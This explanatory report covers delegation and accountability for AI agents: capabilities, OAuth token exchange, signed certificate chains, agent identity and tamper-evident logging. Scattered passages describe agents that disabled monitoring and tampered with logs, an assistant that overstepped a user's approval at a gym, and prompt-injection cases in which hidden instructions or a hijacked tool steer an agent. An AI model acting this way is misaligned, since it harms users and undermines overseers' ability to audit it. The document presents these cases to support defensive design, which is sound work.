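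The problem was that the file's name came from the user while the right to write to it came from Tymshare. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler has one capability for the statistics file and receives another from the user for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file cannot give the compiler a capability for it, and typing the file's name does not grant access to it.

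An open file descriptor on Unix works much the same way. In University of Texas lecture slides, also called *The Confused Deputy*, a launcher opens the debugging file with its own limited rights and passes the descriptor to the compiler. The compiler can't access another file by guessing a different number.

A private namespace solves only part of the compiler's problem. Tymshare could have hidden the billing file from the compiler, but the compiler needed the statistics file, so a user could still have given it that file's name. Hardy warns that any solution without capabilities must protect the statistics file too.

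Capabilities help a language model less than they help a compiler. The code of Hardy's compiler determines which capability it uses for each job, but an agent chooses according to the text it has read. An injected instruction may therefore cause the agent to use any capability it holds. The attacker still can't make the agent use a right it doesn't have, but this helps only if the agent has few rights.

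A permission that covers many resources also brings back the old problem of separating a resource's name from the right to use it. Bucci, Caballero and colleagues discuss a permission to query several resources in *Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group. The holder of such a permission has to name the resource separately in each request. The proposed remedy is for the holder to make a narrower permission for the single resource and use that.

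This is an example of attenuation, which means passing on less authority than one holds. If $A_0$ is the set of things Alice may do, $A_1$ what she lets her agent do, and $A_2$ what the agent lets a sub-agent do, then attenuation at every step requires

$$A_2 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0$$

A sub-agent can then never do something that Alice could not.

### Seven properties of sharing

Marc Stiegler, a researcher at HP Labs, listed what people expect when they share things in the physical world. According to *Delegation technologies* (Karp, 2026), his list had six properties because he forgot revocation. Bucci and colleagues use a version with seven. Alan Karp, who edits the draft, has advocated capabilities for decades.

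A copied namespace, such as a Plan 9 process gets with the `RFNAMEG` flag, has some of these properties:

| Property | Meaning | Copied namespace |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic | Alice can delegate without undue delay | Yes, without an administrator |
| Attenuated | She can pass on part of her permissions | Yes, if she removes entries and the agent can't restore them |
| Chained | The recipient can delegate further | Yes, on the same machine |
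| Composable | One request can use permissions from different sources | Yes, a command can use files from several servers |
| Revocable | Somebody can withdraw a permission | Only indirectly |
| Accountable | Each delegator can assign a responsible party | No |
| Cross-organization | Delegation works between organizations that don't trust each other | No |

InferNode's sub-agents get their narrower views from the properties in the second and third rows. Revoking access is harder because the agent's namespace is an independent copy of Alice's. If Alice removes a directory from her own namespace, it stays in the agent's. She can stop the agent. If she followed Moody's advice and offered the agent's files through a separate server program, she can also withdraw only those files by stopping that program.

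Neither method helps with a file server at another company. Alice's machine attached to that server under her user name, and the agent's requests arrive under the same name. The company can't cut off the agent without also cutting off Alice, and its logs record the agent's actions as hers. The limits she put on the agent exist only in her own kernel, so the company can't check or rely on them.

Alice might want to avoid some of these difficulties by forbidding her agent to delegate at all. Karp opposes such bans in *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern*, and Bucci and colleagues explain how people get around them. Someone who may not pass on a permission can share the secret that grants it, which often grants other permissions too. If that is impossible, they can forward another party's requests as their own. Either way, the log no longer shows who used the permission. Bucci and colleagues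 recommend stating a preference against further delegation but leaving it technically possible.

The argument is strong for people in an office and for agents with open network access, but weaker for an agent in a tight sandbox, which can't forward requests on behalf of a program it can't contact. Bucci and colleagues accept that the most restrictive environments can prevent such forwarding.

### Impersonation and delegation in OAuth

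Web services mostly handle delegation through OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. An authorization server issues the application a token, which the application sends with its requests.

A token can represent either impersonation or delegation. Bucci and colleagues illustrate impersonation with a nightclub where each member has a secret code. If a member tells a friend the code, the friend can get in, but the club can't tell the two apart, and the member can't withdraw the friend's access without changing the code. Delegation requires that the member can revoke the friend's access separately and that the club can attribute each visit to the right person. Pasting a personal GitHub token into an agent's prompt is impersonation in this sense.

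Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, the internet standard RFC 8693, define how a program can exchange one token for another and how the new token can show delegation. Suppose Alice's coding agent asks a sub-agent to run the tests on a company test service:

1. The coding agent already has a token with Alice as the subject and itself as the actor. It sends this token to the sub-agent with the task.
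2. The sub-agent sends the authorization server the token it received, along with a token that identifies the sub-agent. It names the test service and the scope it wants.
3. The server checks both tokens and applies its own policy. A claim called `may_act` in the first token can list who may act for Alice.
4. The server issues a new token for the test service.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

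```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://tests.example.com",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "sub": "alice@example.com",
  "scope": "tests:run",
  "act": {
    "sub": "test-runner",
    "act": {
      "sub": "coding-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, and the expiry time. `sub` identifies the subject, Alice. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, the test runner, and the inner one identifies the coding agent that acted before it. If the sub-agent had not sent its own token in step 2, the result could only have been an impersonation token naming Alice alone.

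Of the five parts of the record, the token contains the actor, the delegator and a short scope. Its nested claims cover a small part of the provenance, listing the programs the request passed through but not the bug report that prompted it. The token has no standard field for confirmation.

Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, the test service must base its decision only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors in the chain are "informational only", so the service may not refuse the request because it distrusts the coding agent. The standard lets the authorization server decide whether the new scope must be narrower than the old one. It also does not link the tokens after the exchange. If Alice revokes the coding agent's token, the test runner's token may keep working until it expires, unless the system passes revocations on. The example token in the standard limits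 this problem by expiring after one minute.

Different kinds of OAuth token also represent the actor inconsistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format that would also classify the actor, for example as an agent. McGuinness submitted it as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, but it is not an adopted standard. The April 2026 version expired on 1 November.

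### Signed chains and trusted servers

In OAuth, every further delegation needs the authorization server. Certificate capabilities do without one. Two such formats are zCaps and UCANs, in which each delegator signs a statement that grants permissions to the next party's cryptographic key:

1. The owner of the test service signs a certificate that lets Alice's key run tests and read and delete the results.
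2. Alice signs one that lets her agent's key run tests and read the results.
3. The agent signs one that lets the sub-agent's key run tests.
4. The sub-agent signs its request and sends it with the chain of certificates.
5. The test service checks every signature, and checks that no certificate grants more than the one before it.

Alice and the agent can take steps 2 and 3 without a network connection. The service doesn't need accounts for either agent.

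Zagidulin and Caballero (2026), in *Delegated Authority Evaluations*, compare these formats with OAuth and several other systems. Their document is a working-group draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation. It also covers AAuth, an IETF draft by one of OAuth's authors, in which each agent signs its requests and a "person server" chosen by the user manages what the agent may do. Some of their verdicts are:

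| Criterion | OAuth 2.0 | AAuth (draft) | zCaps and UCANs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attenuation | Only through the server | Partial | Yes |
| Agent and responsible party distinguishable | Yes, if the application authenticates with its own key | Yes | Partial |
| Resistance to the confused deputy | Partial | Yes in three of four modes | Yes |
| Expressing policies | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Chained delegation | Partial | Yes | Yes |
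| Works across organizations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Revocable by the holder or someone in the chain | Partial | Partial | Yes |

Most of the criteria come from Stiegler's list, and Karp contributed to the evaluation, so capabilities predictably do well. The verdicts are based largely on the specifications rather than on trials with agents. The document does acknowledge weaknesses in the approach it favours. The keys in a zCap or UCAN chain don't identify the accountable person or company, and the formats have space for conditions such as "only during working hours" but no agreed vocabulary for them.

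The clearest disagreement is over attenuation. A certificate chain enforces $A_2 \subseteq A_1$ mathematically. AAuth drops this requirement when one service calls another, and instead has the person server judge each call against the user's overall task (the "mission"). The draft argues that this is more flexible. For example, a test service might need to write to a cache that Alice's agent has no right to touch, and a strict subset rule would forbid passing that right along the chain. But the test service could instead use its own right to write to its cache, as Hardy's compiler did for its statistics file. That seems better where possible, because a person server that misjudges a mission can give a sub-agent more authority than Alice's agent ever had.

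Revocation remains unsolved when part of the network is unreachable. Zagidulin and Caballero found that every system they examined depends on a server or store receiving notice of the revocation, and none specifies what happens if the notice can't reach it. Short expiry times are the usual fallback.

Revocation can also remove too much access. If Alice and Bob have both authorized the same test-running agent, Alice's withdrawal should not end its work for Bob. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that treats delegations as links in a graph. When one link is revoked, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path authorizes it.

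### Showing a delegation to strangers and lending a workspace

A service that has never dealt with Alice needs a way to check her agent's claims. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) calls for authenticated delegation, which it defines as instructing an AI system so that third parties can verify that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human user, and that it has the permissions it needs for particular actions.

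In South and colleagues' design, the user creates a digital authorization for a particular agent, and the service checks that it is genuine. They say this need not differ much from how a calendar application gets access to a user's calendar today. But the permissions need more care, because the agent decides for itself what to do with them. The requirement applies whether the agent runs on Alice's computer or on its provider's.

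A verified delegation shows that Alice authorized the agent. It does not show that she asked for this particular request. If a web page has tricked the agent into ordering the wrong item, all three facts can still be true. (An individual IETF draft proposes that users sign a receipt for each delegation before the agent starts, which would at least fix what they authorized.)

Sometimes an agent needs to hand over files as well as permissions. *AWCP* (2026) presents a protocol with which one agent, the delegator, lends a workspace to another on a different machine, the executor. If Alice's agent wants a remote agent to run the tests, the exchange has four phases:

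1. **Negotiation.** Alice's agent sends an invitation that describes the task. The remote agent checks it against its own policies and accepts or declines. It can also accept on narrower terms, for example with a shorter lease on the workspace.
2. **Provisioning.** Alice's agent sends the credentials for reaching the workspace, and the remote agent sets up access.
3. **Execution.** The remote agent works on the files with its own tools and sends back progress reports and intermediate results. When it finishes, it closes the connection to the workspace and reports that it is done.
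4. **Completion.** Alice's agent processes the returned files, and both sides disconnect and delete their temporary files.

Every message carries an identifier for the delegation, so both machines can match their records of the same job. The protocol unusually lets the recipient narrow the terms as well. This makes sense because an executor that accepts access it doesn't need risks misusing it.

Lending a workspace is harder to undo than lending permission to run tests. When the lease ends, the remote agent should lose access, but it may already have copied the files. Alice's agent should therefore send only the part of the project that the tests need. The remote machine also needs its own sandbox, because it will run a stranger's code.

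### Whether an agent needs its own identity

The test runner's token identifies the agents as separate actors with their own names, though not everyone agrees that they should be. Auth0, which sells login software, argues that agents need identities distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. It objects that OAuth delegation gives an agent the same authority as its user. This is true of a broad grant, but a well-chosen scope can narrow it. Revocation and logging are better reasons for separate identities. If the agent uses Alice's identity, nobody can revoke its access without revoking hers, or tell later which of them deleted a file.

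Bucci and colleagues doubt that an agent's identity means much. They compare it to the identification number of a car that has hit someone, when the victim wants to know who was driving. An agent may exist for only a few seconds, and a malicious user can replace a blocked agent with an identical one. If a job starts a new agent every hour, it isn't clear whether these are one agent or many. Authentication also depends on secrets, which an attacker may be able to talk a language model into revealing. They argue that an agent can never be the responsible party, and that responsibility has to be traced to whoever gave it the task, or perhaps to the provider of the model or tools.

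They don't claim this settles who is to blame. In the same draft, they concede that holding the user responsible seems unfair if the prompt was innocent and the agent did something harmful in carrying it out.

*Agents Are More Like Humans Than Workloads* contrasts agents with workloads, which are server programs whose permitted connections administrators can list in advance. It argues that methods developed for people, such as consent, delegation and session limits, suit agents better. An agent can then have its own identity without being managed like a server.

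An identifier for the agent is useful for stopping it and reading the logs, while the user's identity is needed for assigning responsibility. Block, a payments company, built its own system to combine the two. A service there can evaluate a request as coming from a particular user, through a particular program, with a limited set of delegated rights.

However, an agent's identity is a poor basis for granting rights. In AAuth's simplest mode, a service decides what to allow from the agent's identity alone. Those rights then apply to every request the agent makes, whoever prompted it, so they are ambient authority again. Zagidulin and Caballero rate AAuth lower because of this mode.

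It is hard to give an agent a separate identity on Alice's own computer, because her other programs can normally read any key the agent stores there. The password manager company 1Password has outlined an architecture that would give a local program a short-lived identity without storing a long-lived key on disk. The company calls this outline aspirational and does not claim that anyone has fully built it.

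A sandbox could help here. Karp proposes the Agent Policy Enforcer, a program with no AI that keeps all the secrets and uses them for the agent when its policy allows. OpenShell's supervisor already does this for credentials. It could also sign requests with the agent's identity, so neither the agent nor Alice's other sandboxed programs would need the signing key.

### Whether a scope can express what the user wants

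Even if a bank knows who is acting for whom, the scope of the agent's authority may not match what Alice intended. Bucci and colleagues give the example of a user who wants an agent to pay bills the day before they are due. The agent needs permission to move money, but a general permission would also let it invest the user's savings in a risky venture.

One answer is to write more precise scopes. OAuth scopes are short strings whose meaning each service defines, and a service that offers only `payments` can't express much. Other formats allow explicit conditions. KYA-OS, a capability format in Zagidulin and Caballero's comparison, has standard conditions for an expiry time and a maximum amount. Alice's $480 invoice is almost an ideal case for these conditions because, with a fixed payee as well, the bank can enforce the limit without understanding why she wants to pay.

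Actions that are each within the limit can still be harmful in combination. If the scope allows payments of up to $480 and doesn't specify how many, the agent could pay the invoice five times. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a session history and a budget, and uses them to reject prohibited combinations. It would reject the repeated payments.

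But no limit on the payment can establish that the invoice is genuine. If a forger has changed the account number and Alice's agent copies it into the scope, the bank will correctly enforce a permission to pay the forger. The survey similarly notes that a model may choose the initial scope, and cryptographic attenuation only ensures that later delegations don't exceed it. Provenance and confirmation are the useful parts of the record here, because Alice could see that the account number came from an email and compare it with an earlier invoice.

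The gap is wider for programming, where Alice can't list in advance everything a bug fix will need. Bucci and colleagues conclude that the least privilege an agent needs changes as it works. They want a separate mechanism to adapt the permissions while still enforcing firm limits, and they think the program managing the policy probably can't be a language model. Asking the user for each new permission leads to approval fatigue, and they expect users will eventually grant broad permissions to stop the interruptions.

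AAuth's person server is one attempt at such a mechanism, because it evaluates each request against the mission. Zagidulin and Caballero also mention practitioners who write conditions in ordinary language and have a language model interpret them, reportedly with surprisingly good results. This could express "pay the invoice only if the goods have arrived", which a numerical limit can't. But the model would have to rely on evidence of arrival, such as a delivery note, which the forger could also supply.

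## Recording who acted and on whose behalf

However carefully Alice limits her agent, it may still delete a useful test or pay a forged invoice. Somebody then has to find out what happened, which agent did it, and who is accountable. A log can record that a file disappeared without identifying the agent that deleted it, or identify the agent without showing whether Alice, a colleague or an attacker caused the deletion. The five-part delegation record has a place for these facts, but only a trustworthy program can fill it in.

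### One line in Alice's log

Suppose Alice's computer logs deletions, and she finds this line (in simplified form):

```
14:02:11 uid=1000 pid=48213 exe=/usr/bin/rm path=/home/alice/project/tests/test_login.py result=ok
```

The line is good evidence that the `rm` command deleted a test at 14:02. But 1000 is Alice's user number, which her agent's process inherited from her login, so the entry would have the same user number and program name if she had typed the command herself. The process number, 48213, belongs to a single run of `rm` that ended almost at once. Alice could trace that run back to the agent only if her computer had also logged which process started which.

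*Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns that running agents under a user's local account undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove that somebody took an action so that they can't credibly deny it later. If Alice's employer asks about the missing test, she can blame the agent, and the log won't show whether she is telling the truth.

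A separate user account for the agent would put a different number in the log, which identifies the agent as long as no other agent uses the account. When several agents share one identity, as OpenAI's agents did with their credential for the package service, they again can't be told apart in the log. Even a number used by only one agent doesn't show who gave that agent its task.

### Recording at the boundary

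A program that supplies a private view handles the agent's requests, so it can also record them. Plan 9's `iostats` did this in the early 1990s. It runs a command in a separate namespace and passes the command's 9P messages on to the real file servers. According to its manual page, *IOSTATS(4)*, when the command ends it reports the amount of data for each type of message and the number of times the command opened, read and wrote each file. An option saves all the traffic to a log, including that of any child processes.

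Bell Labs used `iostats` to measure performance, and Pike and colleagues suggest using it to find out how heavily the window system uses the display and the font files. If Alice ran her agent under `iostats`, the log would contain only the agent's requests, because her own programs would be outside that namespace. The log would therefore separate her actions from the agent's even though both have the same user number. Network connections are files on Plan 9, so the log should also contain the addresses the agent connected to.

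`iostats` can't record what a program reads from standard input or writes to standard output. Inferno's version of the *IOSTATS(4)* manual page warns that a program can fool `iostats` by making new mounts outside its view. So a process that can use the routes Moody describes to get back what its view leaves out can also escape the record. Alice would have to close those routes before she could rely on the log.

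A boundary can also hide activity that was visible before. For example, companies' security software couldn't monitor what happened inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic learned of the problem when companies evaluating Cowork asked why. Some of them had to monitor every computer to comply with their own security rules.

Cowork instead offers event logs, which help administrators reconstruct an incident but not interrupt one. Security software that watches a process live may be able to stop a theft partway through, while an administrator who fetches the log that evening learns of it only after it has succeeded. A company using Cowork also has to rely on records from the product it is trying to check. Programs at the boundary could send their records out immediately, as an `iostats` log could, but these would cover only files and connections, not the processes inside the virtual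 machine.

### Telescript's named agents

A shop on another computer has to learn from the agent itself whom to bill or blame, because the logs on Alice's computer don't help it. Telescript, a system for agents that travelled between computers, addressed this problem. Its developer, General Magic, announced it in *Telescript Technologies at Heart of Next-Generation Electronic Services* (1994) as a way to send out agents that would work for their owners. To buy theatre tickets, Alice's agent would pause on her handheld device, travel with its data to the ticket seller's computer, continue running there and later return.

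Each agent had a "telename" with two parts, an authority and an identity. *Mobile Agent White Paper* (White, 1996) defines the authority as the person or organization in the physical world that the agent represents, and the identity as what distinguishes agents with the same authority. A shop could therefore bill Alice for what her agent bought, turn away agents from people it didn't trust, and tell two of Alice's agents apart.

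According to White, agents could "neither withhold nor falsify their authorities". An agent could enter a new region, meaning a group of places on computers with the same operator, only if the region it came from supplied proof of the agent's authority that the new region accepted. This proof was sometimes cryptographic. *More crypto in real life…*, a 1994 mailing-list message, adds that agents ran in an interpreted language that gave them no direct access to a computer's memory. This presumably also kept them from rewriting their own names. Alice could also limit her agents' rights. An agent could give the agents it created only rights it had itself, and had to share its spending limits with them.

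The telename identified the party to bill, but it couldn't show that this party wanted the purchase. One example of an "owner" in the message is the handheld device an agent came from, so if a thief had used Alice's device, the telename would presumably still have identified Alice. The telename also couldn't record a chain of several agents.

White counted the loss of anonymity as a benefit, because viruses depend on anonymity. But every shop would also have learned who Alice was, even if her agent only compared prices, and White doesn't discuss this drawback.

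### Horton adds blame to capabilities

Capabilities raise the opposite difficulty, because they work for whoever holds them. A service that receives a request through a capability doesn't automatically learn who sent it, and critics saw this as a reason to avoid capabilities. Miller, Donnelley and Karp responded in 2007 with a protocol called Horton, described in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*. They wanted a system to limit damage in advance and also let people find and cut off whoever caused it. For example, if visitors to a wiki can change its pages but not its history, an editor can restore a damaged page and then block the vandal.

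Horton puts two small programs on each connection between parties. The proxy, on the sender's side, records who is responsible for serving a request. The stub, on the receiver's side, records who is responsible for making it. Suppose Alice's coding agent has such connections to Bob's test runner and to Carol's store of test data, and wants the runner to use the store:

1. The coding agent sends the runner a request with a reference to the store. Alice's proxy for Bob intercepts it.
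2. The proxy asks Carol's stub for Alice to create another stub, for Bob's use.
3. Carol's side creates the stub, labels it with Bob's identity and returns it to Alice's proxy in a sealed package that only Bob can open.
4. Alice's proxy logs that Bob is responsible for serving the request, and sends the request and the package to Bob's stub.
5. Bob's stub unseals the package, creates a proxy labelled with Carol's identity, and logs that Alice is responsible for the request.
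6. The runner receives the request with a working reference to the store. Whenever it uses the reference, Carol's log names Bob.

The coding agent, the runner and the store need no changes, because the proxies and stubs do all the extra work.

The package protects against two kinds of false blame. If Alice could open it, she could send the store requests that Carol would log as Bob's. If Bob could open it without Carol's participation, Alice could give him a fake package that led to a faulty store of her own, and Bob would blame Carol. Bob's side therefore responds with a second sealed box that only Carol can open, and Carol's side uses the contents of that box to hand over the stub.

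Alice could ignore the protocol and give Bob's runner her own access to the store, but Carol would then blame her for whatever the runner did. This gives Alice a good reason to follow it. If she does, and the runner damages the data, Carol can shut off Bob's stub and leave Alice's working.

Horton's identities are cryptographic keys or their equivalent in a programming language, and "Bob" may just be another name for Alice. Carol can blame Bob instead of Alice only after she learns that the two are independent. This matters for software agents because a user can easily create a new identity for each one. Miller and colleagues deliberately avoided non-repudiation. Each party keeps its own log and can put false entries in it, so Carol's log gives her enough reason to stop dealing with Bob, but it does not prove his misconduct to anyone else.

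### Signed delegation receipts

Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, tries to create evidence that outsiders can check. When an agent does something its user never asked for, the operator, the company that builds and deploys the agent, often has the only record of what the user authorized, and the operator may be at fault.

In Nelson's protocol, Alice signs a receipt that lists the agent's permitted and forbidden actions, sets a start and end time, and includes a hash of the operator's instructions to the agent. A hash is a short code computed from data, and in practice any change to the data produces a different code. The receipt then goes to an append-only log, which accepts new entries but does not allow changes to old ones. The agent may begin only after the log has confirmed the receipt.

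As the agent works, it signs an entry for each action, with the time, the destination, a hash of the data involved and a reference to Alice's receipt. An investigator can compare these entries with what Alice signed. If the agent starts a sub-agent, the sub-agent gets its own receipt, which refers to Alice's receipt and must stay within that receipt's scope.

Nelson also proposes a way to help Alice decide what to permit. The agent first simulates the task in a sandbox with no access to real resources, and the system records what the agent tries to reach. Alice then reads a plain-language summary and signs only what she approves. This could work well for routine jobs, but for a bug fix, the simulation may never lead the agent to the library that contains the bug.

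Nelson says the public log is enough to prove whenever the operator departs from its stated instructions. That seems too strong, because the log contains a hash of the instructions the operator showed Alice, and an operator that secretly gave the agent different instructions would have no reason to log those. An optional field ties the receipt to a measurement of the model and its instructions, which would help if trusted hardware took the measurement. The agent could also fail to log an action. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so someone checking the log could detect a later deletion, but not an entry the agent never wrote.

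The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF, and its May 2026 version was due to expire on 22 November. Nelson also runs a hosted service based on it.

### Airlock's ledger

An agent can hide what it did if it writes its own log or can change the log. Abdollahi and colleagues cite audits that found agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. Airlock's supervisor has its own protected machine, which handles all of the agent's file requests and connections. That machine can write the log, which the agent's machine cannot access.

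| Record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Policies | Each set of file or network rules the supervisor's machine loads, with its hash |
| File decisions | Every creation, renaming and deletion, and one summary of reads and writes for each open file |
| Connections | The destination of each new connection from the sandbox |
| Egress | Each connection and name lookup that leaves the supervisor's machine |

Airlock numbers the records and links them by their hashes. If $r_i$ is the content of record $i$ and $H$ is the hash function, then the record's hash is

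$$h_i = H(r_i, h_{i-1})$$

so each hash depends on all the records before it. If somebody changes record 50, its hash no longer matches the one stored in record 51. This is not enough by itself, because an attacker who controlled the whole log could recompute every later hash. Airlock therefore sends the records and a hash that summarizes them to Azure Confidential Ledger, an append-only service outside the computer.

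By default, it does this every two seconds. A new encrypted web connection waits until the ledger confirms its record, because nobody can undo a connection. File operations don't wait. When the agent is idle, Airlock sends a short record every ten seconds so that an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

Suppose an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine at noon. The attacker can't change anything that reached the ledger before noon, but may be able to erase records of file operations, unencrypted web requests and name lookups from the last few seconds before the takeover. Records made after noon can't be used as proof. The log's first entry, signed with the help of the hardware, lists the software the machine started with. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest that a booking website could use this evidence to verify that a request came from an agent confined by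 Airlock under known rules.

The log raised the mean task time from 91.4 to 95.0 seconds, or 4%. Nearly all of the increase came from new encrypted connections, which each waited about a quarter of a second for the ledger. A typical task opened about 15 of them. Recording file operations added only 0.07 seconds per task.

Abdollahi and colleagues don't claim that the log establishes why an agent took a permitted action. It doesn't record incoming traffic or the agent's computations, and its network records include destinations but not contents. In the Claude Cowork case, such a log would have shown a permitted connection to Anthropic's service, but not the attacker's key. The log's entries identify a sandbox, so the company would need a separate record of who started that sandbox and for what task.

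### When every entry looks normal

An attack can go unnoticed even when the log is accurate. Anthropic warns that if hidden instructions cause an agent to send out data through a permitted service, the log contains only a successful, authorized call. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other cybersecurity agencies, describes a purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then uses it to change contracts and approve payments under the agent's trusted identity. The logs look legitimate, so the company notices late.

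Anthropic's conclusion that no signal remains to be found afterwards holds only for logs that leave out what the agent read, though its advice to inspect tool results before the model reads them is sensible. The agencies recommend recording prompts, tool calls, the information tools retrieve and the model's reasoning. With such a log, an investigator might find that Alice's agent had read a bug report with hidden instructions just before it uploaded her files. It would still be hard to prove that the report caused the upload. Repeating the task wouldn't settle the question, because an agent may respond differently to the same prompt.

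A log this detailed is expensive to keep and hard to use. According to the agencies, long chains of reasoning and large amounts of context make logs very big, and much of the material is repetitive or irrelevant. The log also becomes another place where secrets are stored. NIST found that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in logs. If OpenShell logged Alice's requests after adding her real GitHub token, anyone who could read the log could use the token. If it logged the requests before adding the token, the log would contain only the placeholder.

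Privacy is harder to protect, because a record of everything the agent reads may include Alice's email and messages from colleagues who never agreed to the recording. Nobody can delete these messages from an append-only ledger. Nelson's action entries partly avoid this problem by storing only a hash of the data. An investigator can check a separate copy of the data against the hash, and the owner can delete that copy once nobody needs it.

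Logs can also spread an attack, because an agent that reads them during an investigation may follow hidden instructions. Chat messages carry the same risk. After a phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff used their internal chat system to discuss the prompt that had worked, then realized that some of the company's agents read that system. They added a unique marker to the discussion so they would notice if an agent picked up the text.

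### What NIST and the six agencies ask for

NIST is still working out what to recommend. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how agents could log their actions and intentions in a tamper-proof way, and how to connect those actions to a person's authorization. The proposed project would link actions to agents and agents to users, and would track where prompts and data came from. It would begin with agents inside companies, which makes the project more manageable but postpones work on outside agents from untrusted sources, such as a stranger's agent dealing with a bank or shop.

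The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. In the blog post, which draws on those responses, NIST argues that each agent needs its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it. NIST also warns that approval fatigue makes users' approvals a poor basis for accountability.

NIST's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the concept paper used "AI". NIST has published a summary of the responses and accepts comments continuously, but it has not yet published the project description. The project will eventually produce a practical guide with working examples.

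The six agencies' guidance, published in May 2026, is more specific. Its main recommendations on accountability are:

- Give each agent a distinct identity with its own keys, and refuse access to any agent that is not in a trusted register.
- When an agent delegates to another without specific approval, record the chain of permissions and set an expiry time.
- Keep one combined log of the exchanges between agents.
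- Give agents no write access to logs, and hold any request to delete a log until a person has reviewed it.
- Decide in advance who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk.

The rule about deleting logs addresses another of the agencies' examples, in which a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has permission to change those files.

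The guidance is advisory. Australia's agency has continued to promote it, and in August an Australian Signals Directorate (2026) notice applied it to a reported incident in a gym's booking system. An AI assistant had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved this, and the assistant couldn't undo it. Good records could show that the assistant removed the customer and which user it was working for, but someone would still have to decide whether the user, the assistant's developer or the gym was responsible. The agencies therefore want organizations to assign responsibility before they deploy an agent.
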